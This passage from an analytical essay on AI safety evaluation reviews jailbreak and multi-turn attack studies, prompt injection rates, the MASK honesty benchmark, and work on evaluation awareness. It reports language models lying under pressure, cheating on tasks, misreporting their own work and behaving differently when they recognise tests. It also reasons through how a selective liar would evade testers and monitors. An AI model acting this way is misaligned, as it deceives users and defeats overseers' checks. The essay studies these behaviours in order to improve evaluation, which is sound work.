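*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. Newly trained attackers often beat each defended program.

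| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate exploited a new weakness that did not involve rings. The other four used variations of the ring strategy that a human player can easily counter.

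The defences did make attacks harder. When the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move, the separately trained attacker in the table won 4% of games, while the original KataGo had lost 97.3% to its own attacker at that setting. But the separately trained attacker won 81% of games at the lower search setting, and its training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

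Known attacks were easy to defend against. The program that came out of the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, and finding the attacks had taken 18 times as much computing power as training against them. A good score against a fixed collection of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle the next one, which limits what safety rankings can show. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests, among other things, whether language models keep refusing harmful requests under common attack techniques. The test is useful for comparing average performance against known attacks, and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones.

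It is less clear how far the Go results apply to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play training caused it. Language models learn mainly from text, so they may not share this weakness, but there is direct evidence about them.

### How long an expert needs

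The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of advanced models by having experts try to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets one model to answer many different harmful requests.

Getting answers about biological misuse took 10 minutes of effort with one model and over 7 hours with another released six months later. A publicly known weakness was enough for the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack. A worst-case measure would count both models as failures and would not show the fortyfold increase in effort.

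Seven hours is still only a working day. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, but a novice can use an attack that someone else has found and shared. These times therefore apply to the first success, and later ones may take very little effort until the company blocks the attack. If the company has released the model's weights, it cannot fix the copies that other people hold.

Safeguards also vary by topic and provider. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Times across providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. A company that publishes only the figure for its best-defended topic gives readers a poor idea of how well it defends the others.

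More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work a company puts into them. This fits the findings in Go, where superhuman play did not make systems robust.

### One prompt or several turns

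Many safety benchmarks send a model one prompt and score one reply, but a real attacker can respond to a refusal and try again. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-prompt attacks with attacks that continue over several prompts on 15 closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding that models need more protection.

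Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The researchers also analysed 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Success rates for eight of the configurations were as follows.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
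| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Most models did worse over several turns, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better. A buyer who looked only at single prompts would consider Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning equal, but over several turns Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate of the 15 models and Grok without reasoning had the highest.

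Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved Grok's failure rate under multi-turn attacks. The researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed this effect, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. A safety claim therefore has to specify the model's settings, because two customers using the same model may see very different failure rates.

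The single prompts and the conversations came from separate collections, so the number of turns may not be the only reason for the differences. This could help explain the Nova results. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the rates do not predict how often models misbehave in ordinary use. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, a rate near 25% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and by more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed together, so differences of two or three points between models mean little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

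Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes an earlier Cisco study of models with downloadable weights. Attacks over several turns succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times the rate for single prompts. The newer results show that this increase is common but not universal, so developers need to run both kinds of test rather than multiply a single-prompt score by some factor.

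Cisco tested the closed models without the filters and instructions that companies usually add to a product. Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Her study did not measure this, but the British results support her claim, because the institute's experts attacked systems with the companies' own safeguards in place.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends, among other things, testing whole conversations, because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard explains that Anthropic has a second model play the user and react to each reply, so the same test can develop differently each time.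 The whole conversation counts as a failure if any reply is inappropriate.

That rule can give very different numbers from a count of successful attacks, which is what Cisco reported. Suppose every conversation contains five attacks and 10% of all attacks succeed. If successes are independent, the share of conversations with at least one failure is

$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%.$$

If the successes all fall in the same conversations, it is only 10%. Readers need to know which unit a developer counted before they compare two published rates.

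Anthropic also warns against treating refusal as the goal. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test but fail a user in crisis. The Artificial Analysis index partly addresses this by also testing harmless requests, although it gives more weight to refusals of harmful ones.

### Whether attacks matter in ordinary use

Few people spend seven hours trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, so a developer might object that these results concern rare use.

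This is reasonable for some claims. People mostly use KataGo to practise and to analyse games, and its vulnerability to the ring strategy makes it little worse for either. The bank may decide to tolerate a customer who spends an evening extracting a wrong fee, as long as its safety claim explicitly excludes such customers.

Even if a failure is rare in ordinary use, someone who searches for it may find it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attack. The years without incident reflected how people normally play Go. Once the strategy was public, people could use it whenever they liked. If a failure could help someone make a biological weapon, one person finding it may be enough to cause the harm.

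The attacker can also be someone other than the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a user's AI agent will read, such as a web page. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 15 such attacks on recent models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives success rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 2.3%, an attacker whose instructions reach 1,000 agents in ordinary use can expect to take over about 23 of them.

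### Long conversations without an attacker

Conversations can also become long without anyone intending harm. Someone may discuss an illness with a chatbot for weeks, or leave an agent to work through the night. Ordinary use can therefore exceed the lengths that were tested, just as the number of simultaneous requests exceeded the tested range during the San Francisco power cut.

A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail, even if each reply is as safe as the first. The probability of failure per reply may also rise, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and an early mistake can influence everything after it. Conley and Chang cite research that found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one, but that research involved attackers, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary users.

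An average over all replies could easily hide such a rise. Suppose one reply in 1,000 comes after the hundredth in its conversation, and the model fails on 1% of these late replies but on only 0.001% of the others. The overall failure rate is about one in 50,000, and a test of 10,000 randomly chosen replies has an 82% chance of showing no failure. Yet if failures are independent, a user who continues for another 100 replies after the hundredth has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Developers should therefore report failure rates by position in the conversation as well as overall.

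A developer who wants to show that the failure rate at the two-hundredth reply is below one in 10,000 needs, by the rule of three, 30,000 conversations of that length with no failure at that reply, or six million replies in total. Replaying recorded conversations would reduce this to 30,000 new replies, but an older model would have written the 199 replies before each one.

An operator can also cap conversations at the longest length tested. This keeps the system within its tested range, but a person who has spent hours describing a crisis may not want to start again.

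## Honesty when lying would pay

A false answer sometimes serves the operator, the user or the model's assigned goal better than a true one. This can put a model under pressure to lie even without an attacker or a long conversation. For example, a bank creates this kind of pressure if it tells the assistant that answers questions about fees to keep customers from leaving.

### Honesty and accuracy

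As in the bank's safety claim, a system's belief is the answer it gives when it has no reason to be dishonest. An answer is honest if it matches that belief and accurate if it matches the facts. Suppose closing an account costs $30.

| What the assistant believes and says | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Its fee table is out of date, so it believes the fee is $20 and quotes $20. | Yes | No |
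| It believes the fee is $30 and quotes $50 to keep the customer. | No | No |
| It believes the fee is $20 and quotes $30 to keep the customer. | No | Yes |

The first answer is an honest mistake. The third is a lie that happens to be true, so a test that only checks answers against the facts would pass it.

The definition of a lie needs a further condition to account for role-play. If a customer asks for a comic sketch about a greedy bank clerk, the assistant may write that closing an account costs a million dollars. The assistant doesn't believe this, but nobody will mistake it for the real fee. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true. By this definition, the sketch is not a lie. Role-play would involve lying if the bank told the assistant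 to play a human employee and the customer did not know it was an AI.

A true statement can also mislead. A customer asks whether leaving the bank will cost anything, and the assistant replies that the bank abolished its transfer fee last year, without mentioning the $30 fee for closing the account. The reply is true and the assistant believes it, so it counts as accurate and honest, but the customer will probably conclude that leaving is free. Ren and colleagues deliberately count only explicit falsehoods, so a good score on their test is no evidence about omissions. The bank would need a separate claim, for example that the assistant mentions every fee that applies.

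### How MASK detects a lie

Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. A model can score higher on such a test by learning more facts, even if it lies just as often. Their own benchmark, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

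Each example concerns something that has a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test then has three steps:

1. **Elicit the belief.** The tester asks about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts there are two more questions that approach it indirectly. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief on the matter and cannot lie about it.
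2. **Apply pressure.** Another prompt puts the model in a situation where the truth gets in the way of some other aim, such as writing a persuasive press statement.
3. **Compare.** A judge model reduces each answer to a definite value, or to none if the answer is vague. A program then checks whether the value under pressure matches the belief. If the two differ, the answer counts as a lie.

MASK's accuracy score compares the belief from the first step with the facts, and ignores what the model said under pressure.

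*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts give the model a reason to misstate a widely known fact. Others tell it a fact privately and encourage it to tell the user something different. The first step is unnecessary for these because the fact is already in the prompt. A third kind tests whether the model stands by a falsehood it has already produced. The rest ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or produce disinformation.

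Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten for which they list exact figures, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1) but less honest (−0.60). Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful helped only somewhat, raising the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points.

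The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model scores the same for evading a question or having no consistent belief as it does for answering honestly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but no model in the comparison gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, so Claude must have avoided the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of them. A forum post titled *smarter models lie less* objects to this scoring because a model could improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

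### Later scores and the figure of 83%

A July 2025 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gives MASK honesty scores for 21 models and settings. They range from 45% for DeepSeek-V3 to 94% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, and the average is 58%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% for accuracy but 49% for honesty, while QwQ-32B scored 39% for accuracy and 64% for honesty.

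According to *smarter models lie less*, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on avoided lying 95% of the time, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure further progress. Errors by the automatic judge add to this problem. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. If the errors fell equally on lies and on other answers, a model that never lied would appear to lie in about 14% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4's measured lie rate was only 5%, so false alarms must be rarer than 14% for that model, but they could still account for much of the 5%.

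The laboratory's next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives a much more alarming figure for the July experiment. It reports that models showed substantial dishonesty, "with approximately 83% yielding to external pressure", but doesn't specify 83% of what. The figure can't be the share of prompts on which a typical model lied, because even the lowest score in the July table allows for lies on at most 55% of prompts. It also doesn't match a share of the 21 settings, since 17 would be 81% and 18 would be 86%. Unless the laboratory explains the calculation, nobody should quote the figure as a rate of lying. The July scores imply an average rate of about 42%.

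Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's framework accepts a model for release if its dishonesty rate on MASK is below 50%. Eight of the ten models with exact figures in the original MASK study would have met this limit, including GPT-4o. Stelling and colleagues could not see how xAI had derived the limit from any risk analysis.

### Belief, obedience and contrived pressure

One can object that a language model has no stable belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this question is open, and avoid it by defining belief as consistency across related answers. They found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. After GPT-4o had answered, they also asked it whether it had been truthful, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the test measures more than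 random variation.

Under this definition, however, a model that gives the same false answer to the neutral questions and under pressure counts as honest, because MASK records the falsehood as a belief. An assistant that overstates the closing fee no matter how a customer asks would pass. Prompts that supply the fact avoid this problem because the tester knows what information the model had.

A second objection is that a model that writes a falsehood on request is only being obedient. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped to build MASK, reports that 15–25% of the prompts for most kinds of pressure ask for the falsehood directly, compared with about half for disinformation. If obedience explained most of the lies, disinformation prompts should have produced far more than the other kinds, but Ren and colleagues found that no kind produced a disproportionate share. The kinds also differ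 in other ways, so this comparison is inconclusive. Separate scores for direct and indirect prompts would be more informative.

The developers' post about the benchmark, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, describes it as covering cases where people expect honesty and where a falsehood could deceive a user or an audience. Whether the model was following instructions makes no difference to someone who reads a false press statement, but it matters to the bank, which controls its own instructions and mainly needs to know whether the assistant lies without being told to.

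According to Scale Labs, contributors wrote MASK's prompts to defeat particular models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MASK is therefore a stress test and, like Cisco's attacks, cannot predict how often models would fail in everyday use. Prompts aimed at the weaknesses of 2024 models may also be too easy for later ones, which could explain part of the rise in scores.

### The price of honesty

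If a model's lying depends on how much there is to gain, a tester should vary the gain. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) does this with dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences.

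The models tested were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six open-weight models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. When they had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning generally made them more honest, and longer reasoning usually helped more, though the amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

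Deceptive choices were also less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal state often turned a deceptive choice into an honest one, while the reverse was much rarer. Yuan and colleagues infer that deception occupies smaller regions of the model's internal space, so almost any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to move the model back towards honesty. If so, many deceptive answers are unlikely outputs, and repeating the question should expose them.

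Reading the reasoning is less reliable. Yuan and colleagues had another model read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision, and predict what would follow. It was right for 97% of honest decisions but only 53% of deceptive ones. Because it mistook only 3% of honest decisions for deceptive ones, it was not guessing, though Yuan and colleagues compare the 53% to chance. A monitor with these error rates would raise few false alarms but miss nearly half the deception.

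These results concern advice, and a model that recommends honesty to someone else might not be honest about its own work. They also don't fully hold on MASK. In the July 2025 scores, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's honesty from 45% to 52% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 74% to 69%. The dilemmas went up to only $100,000, so an agent negotiating a $50 million contract would be well outside the tested range.

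### Dishonesty from flawed training data

A model can become less honest even if nobody trains it to lie. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on faulty examples in one narrow field starts to misbehave in others. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether this extends to honesty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either correct or incorrect solutions to mathematical problems and then ran part of MASK. On prompts that supply the facts, the model scored 56.9% after training on correct solutions and 34.3% after training on incorrect ones. Training on insecure code lowered its score on disinformation prompts from 71.2% to 36.8%, but training on incorrect mathematics did not lower that score.

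The researchers then mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into an ordinary training set of about 10,000 examples. With 1% bad advice, or roughly 100 examples, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score was a quarter lower than the original model's, and Llama's was 8% lower. Tests of general ability did not reveal this decline. Llama solved 77.4% of a set of school mathematics problems whether the mixture contained no bad advice or 5%.

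Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on four larger models. When 1% of the training data was bad medical advice, the rate of dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 24 for Seed-OSS-36B. The baseline was each model before any further training, so the harmless examples may account for part of the rise. The two studies share several authors, so a replication by another group would be stronger evidence.

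Hu and colleagues' other experiment is less convincing. They simulated conversations between an AI therapist and its users, and trained the therapist on the conversations that users rated highest. Some of the simulated users were "biased" and preferred unhealthy advice. The therapist's score on a separate test of deception rose from 27.9% with no biased users to 30.5% with 10% biased users. The published percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the difference is about five answers, which could easily be chance. With 20% biased users, the score was only 28.8%. It reached 36.5% when every user was biased. That increase is better evidence of an effect, but the situation is much less realistic.

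Something similar has happened in commercial training. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic stopped using a component of Claude Opus 4.7's training, which covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour including dishonesty. A bank that fine-tunes its assistant on old customer emails should therefore repeat its honesty test afterwards, even if the emails contain no lies about fees.

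### False reports by agents

In MASK, someone else gives the model a motive to lie, but an agent can also acquire one from its own task. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave an early example in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), where GPT-4 acted as a share trader in a simulated company that needed better results. The model received an inside tip about a merger and had been told that its manager disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway and gave the manager a different reason for the trade. The researchers didn't instruct it to lie, but they designed the situation to make lying attractive.

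By 2026 models' inaccurate reports about their own work were affecting commercial releases. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Most of what is public comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

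The description of the model as deceptive comes from the Journal's report, and the word "deception" does not appear in Jain's quoted remarks. According to Rai, the Journal reported that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that it did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports an improvement, in that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task. None of these accounts gives a rate, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was.

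An agent that falsely claims to have run a test may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did over several hours of work. The same doubt applies to "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 presented a calculation as a web search. A tester can check whether a report is accurate against a log of the agent's actions. To find out whether the report is honest, the tester would also have to ask the agent in neutral terms what it did and see whether it then answers correctly. Users need accurate reports in either case, but better record-keeping would only help an agent that loses track, not one that misreports what it knows.

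### Lies that the tester cannot detect

All these tests count only the lies that a tester can recognise. A model that lied selectively could pass every one of them, if three premises hold:

1. The model lies only when the gain is large and it expects the lie to go undetected.
2. A test records a lie only if the tester can detect it.
3. Whenever the tester can detect a lie, the model knows this.

The first and third premises imply that the model never lies where the tester could detect it. The second implies that any lie it tells elsewhere goes into the record as an honest answer. The model therefore gets the same perfect score as a completely honest model would.

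The first premise can be made more precise. Let $g$ be the gain from an undetected lie, $c$ the cost of a detected one and $d$ the probability of detection. Lying pays on average if

$$(1-d)\,g>d\,c,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad d<\frac{g}{g+c}.$$

Suppose an AI system loses 99 times as much from a detected lie as it gains from a successful one. Lying is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 1%. It is never worthwhile in a test that checks every answer, but it is if the bank's staff review one real conversation in 1,000. To remove the incentive, they would have to review more than one in 100, or more than one in 11 if the gain were ten times as large.

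More tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose an assessor initially gives a 90% chance that a model is honest, 9% that it lies openly under pressure, and 1% that it lies only when it expects to escape detection. If the model passes a long series of tests, the assessor can rule out open lying. But the probability of selective lying rises slightly, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 91, because a selective liar would pass these tests as reliably as an honest model.

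The argument does not show that such a model exists, and there is evidence against its first premise for the models tested so far. The models in the original MASK study lied about facts that anyone could look up, which a selective liar would avoid. But this evidence weakens as scores improve, since a model that never lies on MASK could be honest or a selective liar. Training could also favour selective lying. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to correct the model's faults with training that rewards the right behaviour. If the judge in such training misses some false reports, the training rewards those too.

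The third premise is the easiest for a tester to attack. A server outside the agent's reach can keep a log of its actions that the agent may not know about, and the tester can compare this log with the agent's report. Such checks work best while they stay secret, because later models may learn about them from published descriptions. An agent that lies only when it expects to get away with it may still misjudge its chances occasionally. If it did so in one test out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it, provided that lying offered a large enough gain in each.

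To refute the second premise, researchers would need a detector that recognises a lie from the model's internal state, without knowing the truth. Yuan and colleagues describe the inability to detect deception in practice as a fundamental limit on efforts to reduce it. Researchers also have to check a detector against known lies, which somebody could already detect by other means, so its success would be uncertain evidence that it could detect other lies.

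A more practical option is for the bank to check every live quote against the fee table before the customer sees it, using a short program like the one that compares the assistant's answers in tests. The chance of detecting a false fee would then be close to 100% in every conversation.

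## Tests that the system can recognise

A program that checks every live quote is present in all of the bank's conversations. A staged test happens only occasionally, and a model may be able to tell when. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It causes the most trouble in tests of extreme conditions, which are hard to stage convincingly. The argument against relying on such tests has three premises and a conclusion:

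1. Staged extreme scenarios look different from ordinary use.
2. Models can detect the difference.
3. Models behave differently when they detect it.
4. Good behaviour in a staged extreme scenario may therefore not carry over to a real one.

Researchers have measured how much tests differ from real use and how well models detect the difference. For a few models, they have also changed the clues that reveal a test, and found that behaviour sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Any conclusion about how models behave in real extreme situations is an inference, because there are hardly any records of such behaviour to compare with the tests.

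### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust only in a laboratory, where a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds without moving the steering wheel. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

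In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken on the road with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, had commissioned the work. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road as well, so it was possible to meet the limit in ordinary driving.

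Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software that recognised the test.

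The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2011, because diesels of many makes polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments. At first the rules allowed 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The test covered temperatures from −7°C to 35°C, which still left out colder days.

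The software in these cars could detect a test without any understanding of regulators, because its inputs differed between the rollers and the road. A language model's behaviour could depend on similar clues. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, and investigators could look for the code and the people who ordered it, but a model can acquire a switch without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and if the scored tasks have recognisable features, the model may learn to behave differently when those features are absent. This may not happen, so the Volkswagen case is no evidence of how common the problem is among models.

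The researchers in West Virginia also had an easier task than someone testing how an AI system behaves in an emergency, because they could find the excess emissions on ordinary drives.

### What models can detect

In their replay study, Williams and colleagues found that models recognise conventional tests much more easily than replayed conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that models in the same study reasoned about how developers might be overseeing them in up to 76% of standard tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

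This kind of reasoning can become more common without any training on safety tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study of "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. In one part of the study, the researchers ran the same safety scenarios on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of alignment, that is, of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

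OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share rose from 2% to 20.6%. It stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the trend either, because in one scenario reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

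According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, more capable models are better at spotting clues that they are being tested, including inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A scenario that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested probably underestimates how often it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open-weight models for a signal that separates tests from real use. In every model, the signal correctly ranked a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK against a message from a real user more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK prompts showed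 no sign that the model had noticed a test. The strength of the signal also hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator once declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A model that recognises tests but never mentions them could also produce unreliable results, without evaluators noticing.

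*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) objects to the word "awareness". It discusses an earlier study in which models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. The paper argues that this does not show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as sorting photographs of rooms from photographs of fields does not show that an image classifier knows whether its computer is indoors. This is a fair objection to the claim about knowledge, but for safety it matters only whether a system's behaviour changes with the clues, as it did in the cars, which had no awareness.

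### Whether behaviour changes

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of tests with real use. It examines how six models respond to a warning in the middle of a long task, both in a staged test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Contrary to expectation, all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use. The gap was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

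The models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the staged cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would make ignoring the warning the right answer.

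Those figures are correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective or a wrong one shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The staged and real cases were only roughly comparable, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result suggests that a recognisable test can make a model look worse than it is. Such a test may remain useful for ranking models, since OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use.

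Another small experiment found a large effect in the direction people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose this line because it had looked the most promising in earlier trials. The line also identifies behaviour as what the test measures, so it may have worked in the same way as the objectives that Hsu and Arnesen supplied.

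The word "graded" can have the opposite effect on a model with a different history. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This model still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked. It agreed once the prompt said that its work would be graded and the grader was visible in its environment. The model acquired this dependence on grading through training, and nobody had programmed a rule connecting grading with terrorism.

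Researchers have also tried to suppress test recognition by changing the model's internals. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the changes made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model may have behaved well before the changes because it suspected a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation, that such changes also damage the model's tendency to refuse.

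Researchers found the 5,000 neurons in each of several open-weight models whose activity changed most when the reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their average values for other text. Before this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of test mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. Some of the neurons contribute directly to refusal, and when the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of tests stayed rare. An increase in misbehaviour after such an intervention is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the model had been behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

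### Why a recognition rate is not enough

Suppose a model recognises 80% of staged tests but suspects a test in only 10% of similar real situations. It fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. The failure rates are then

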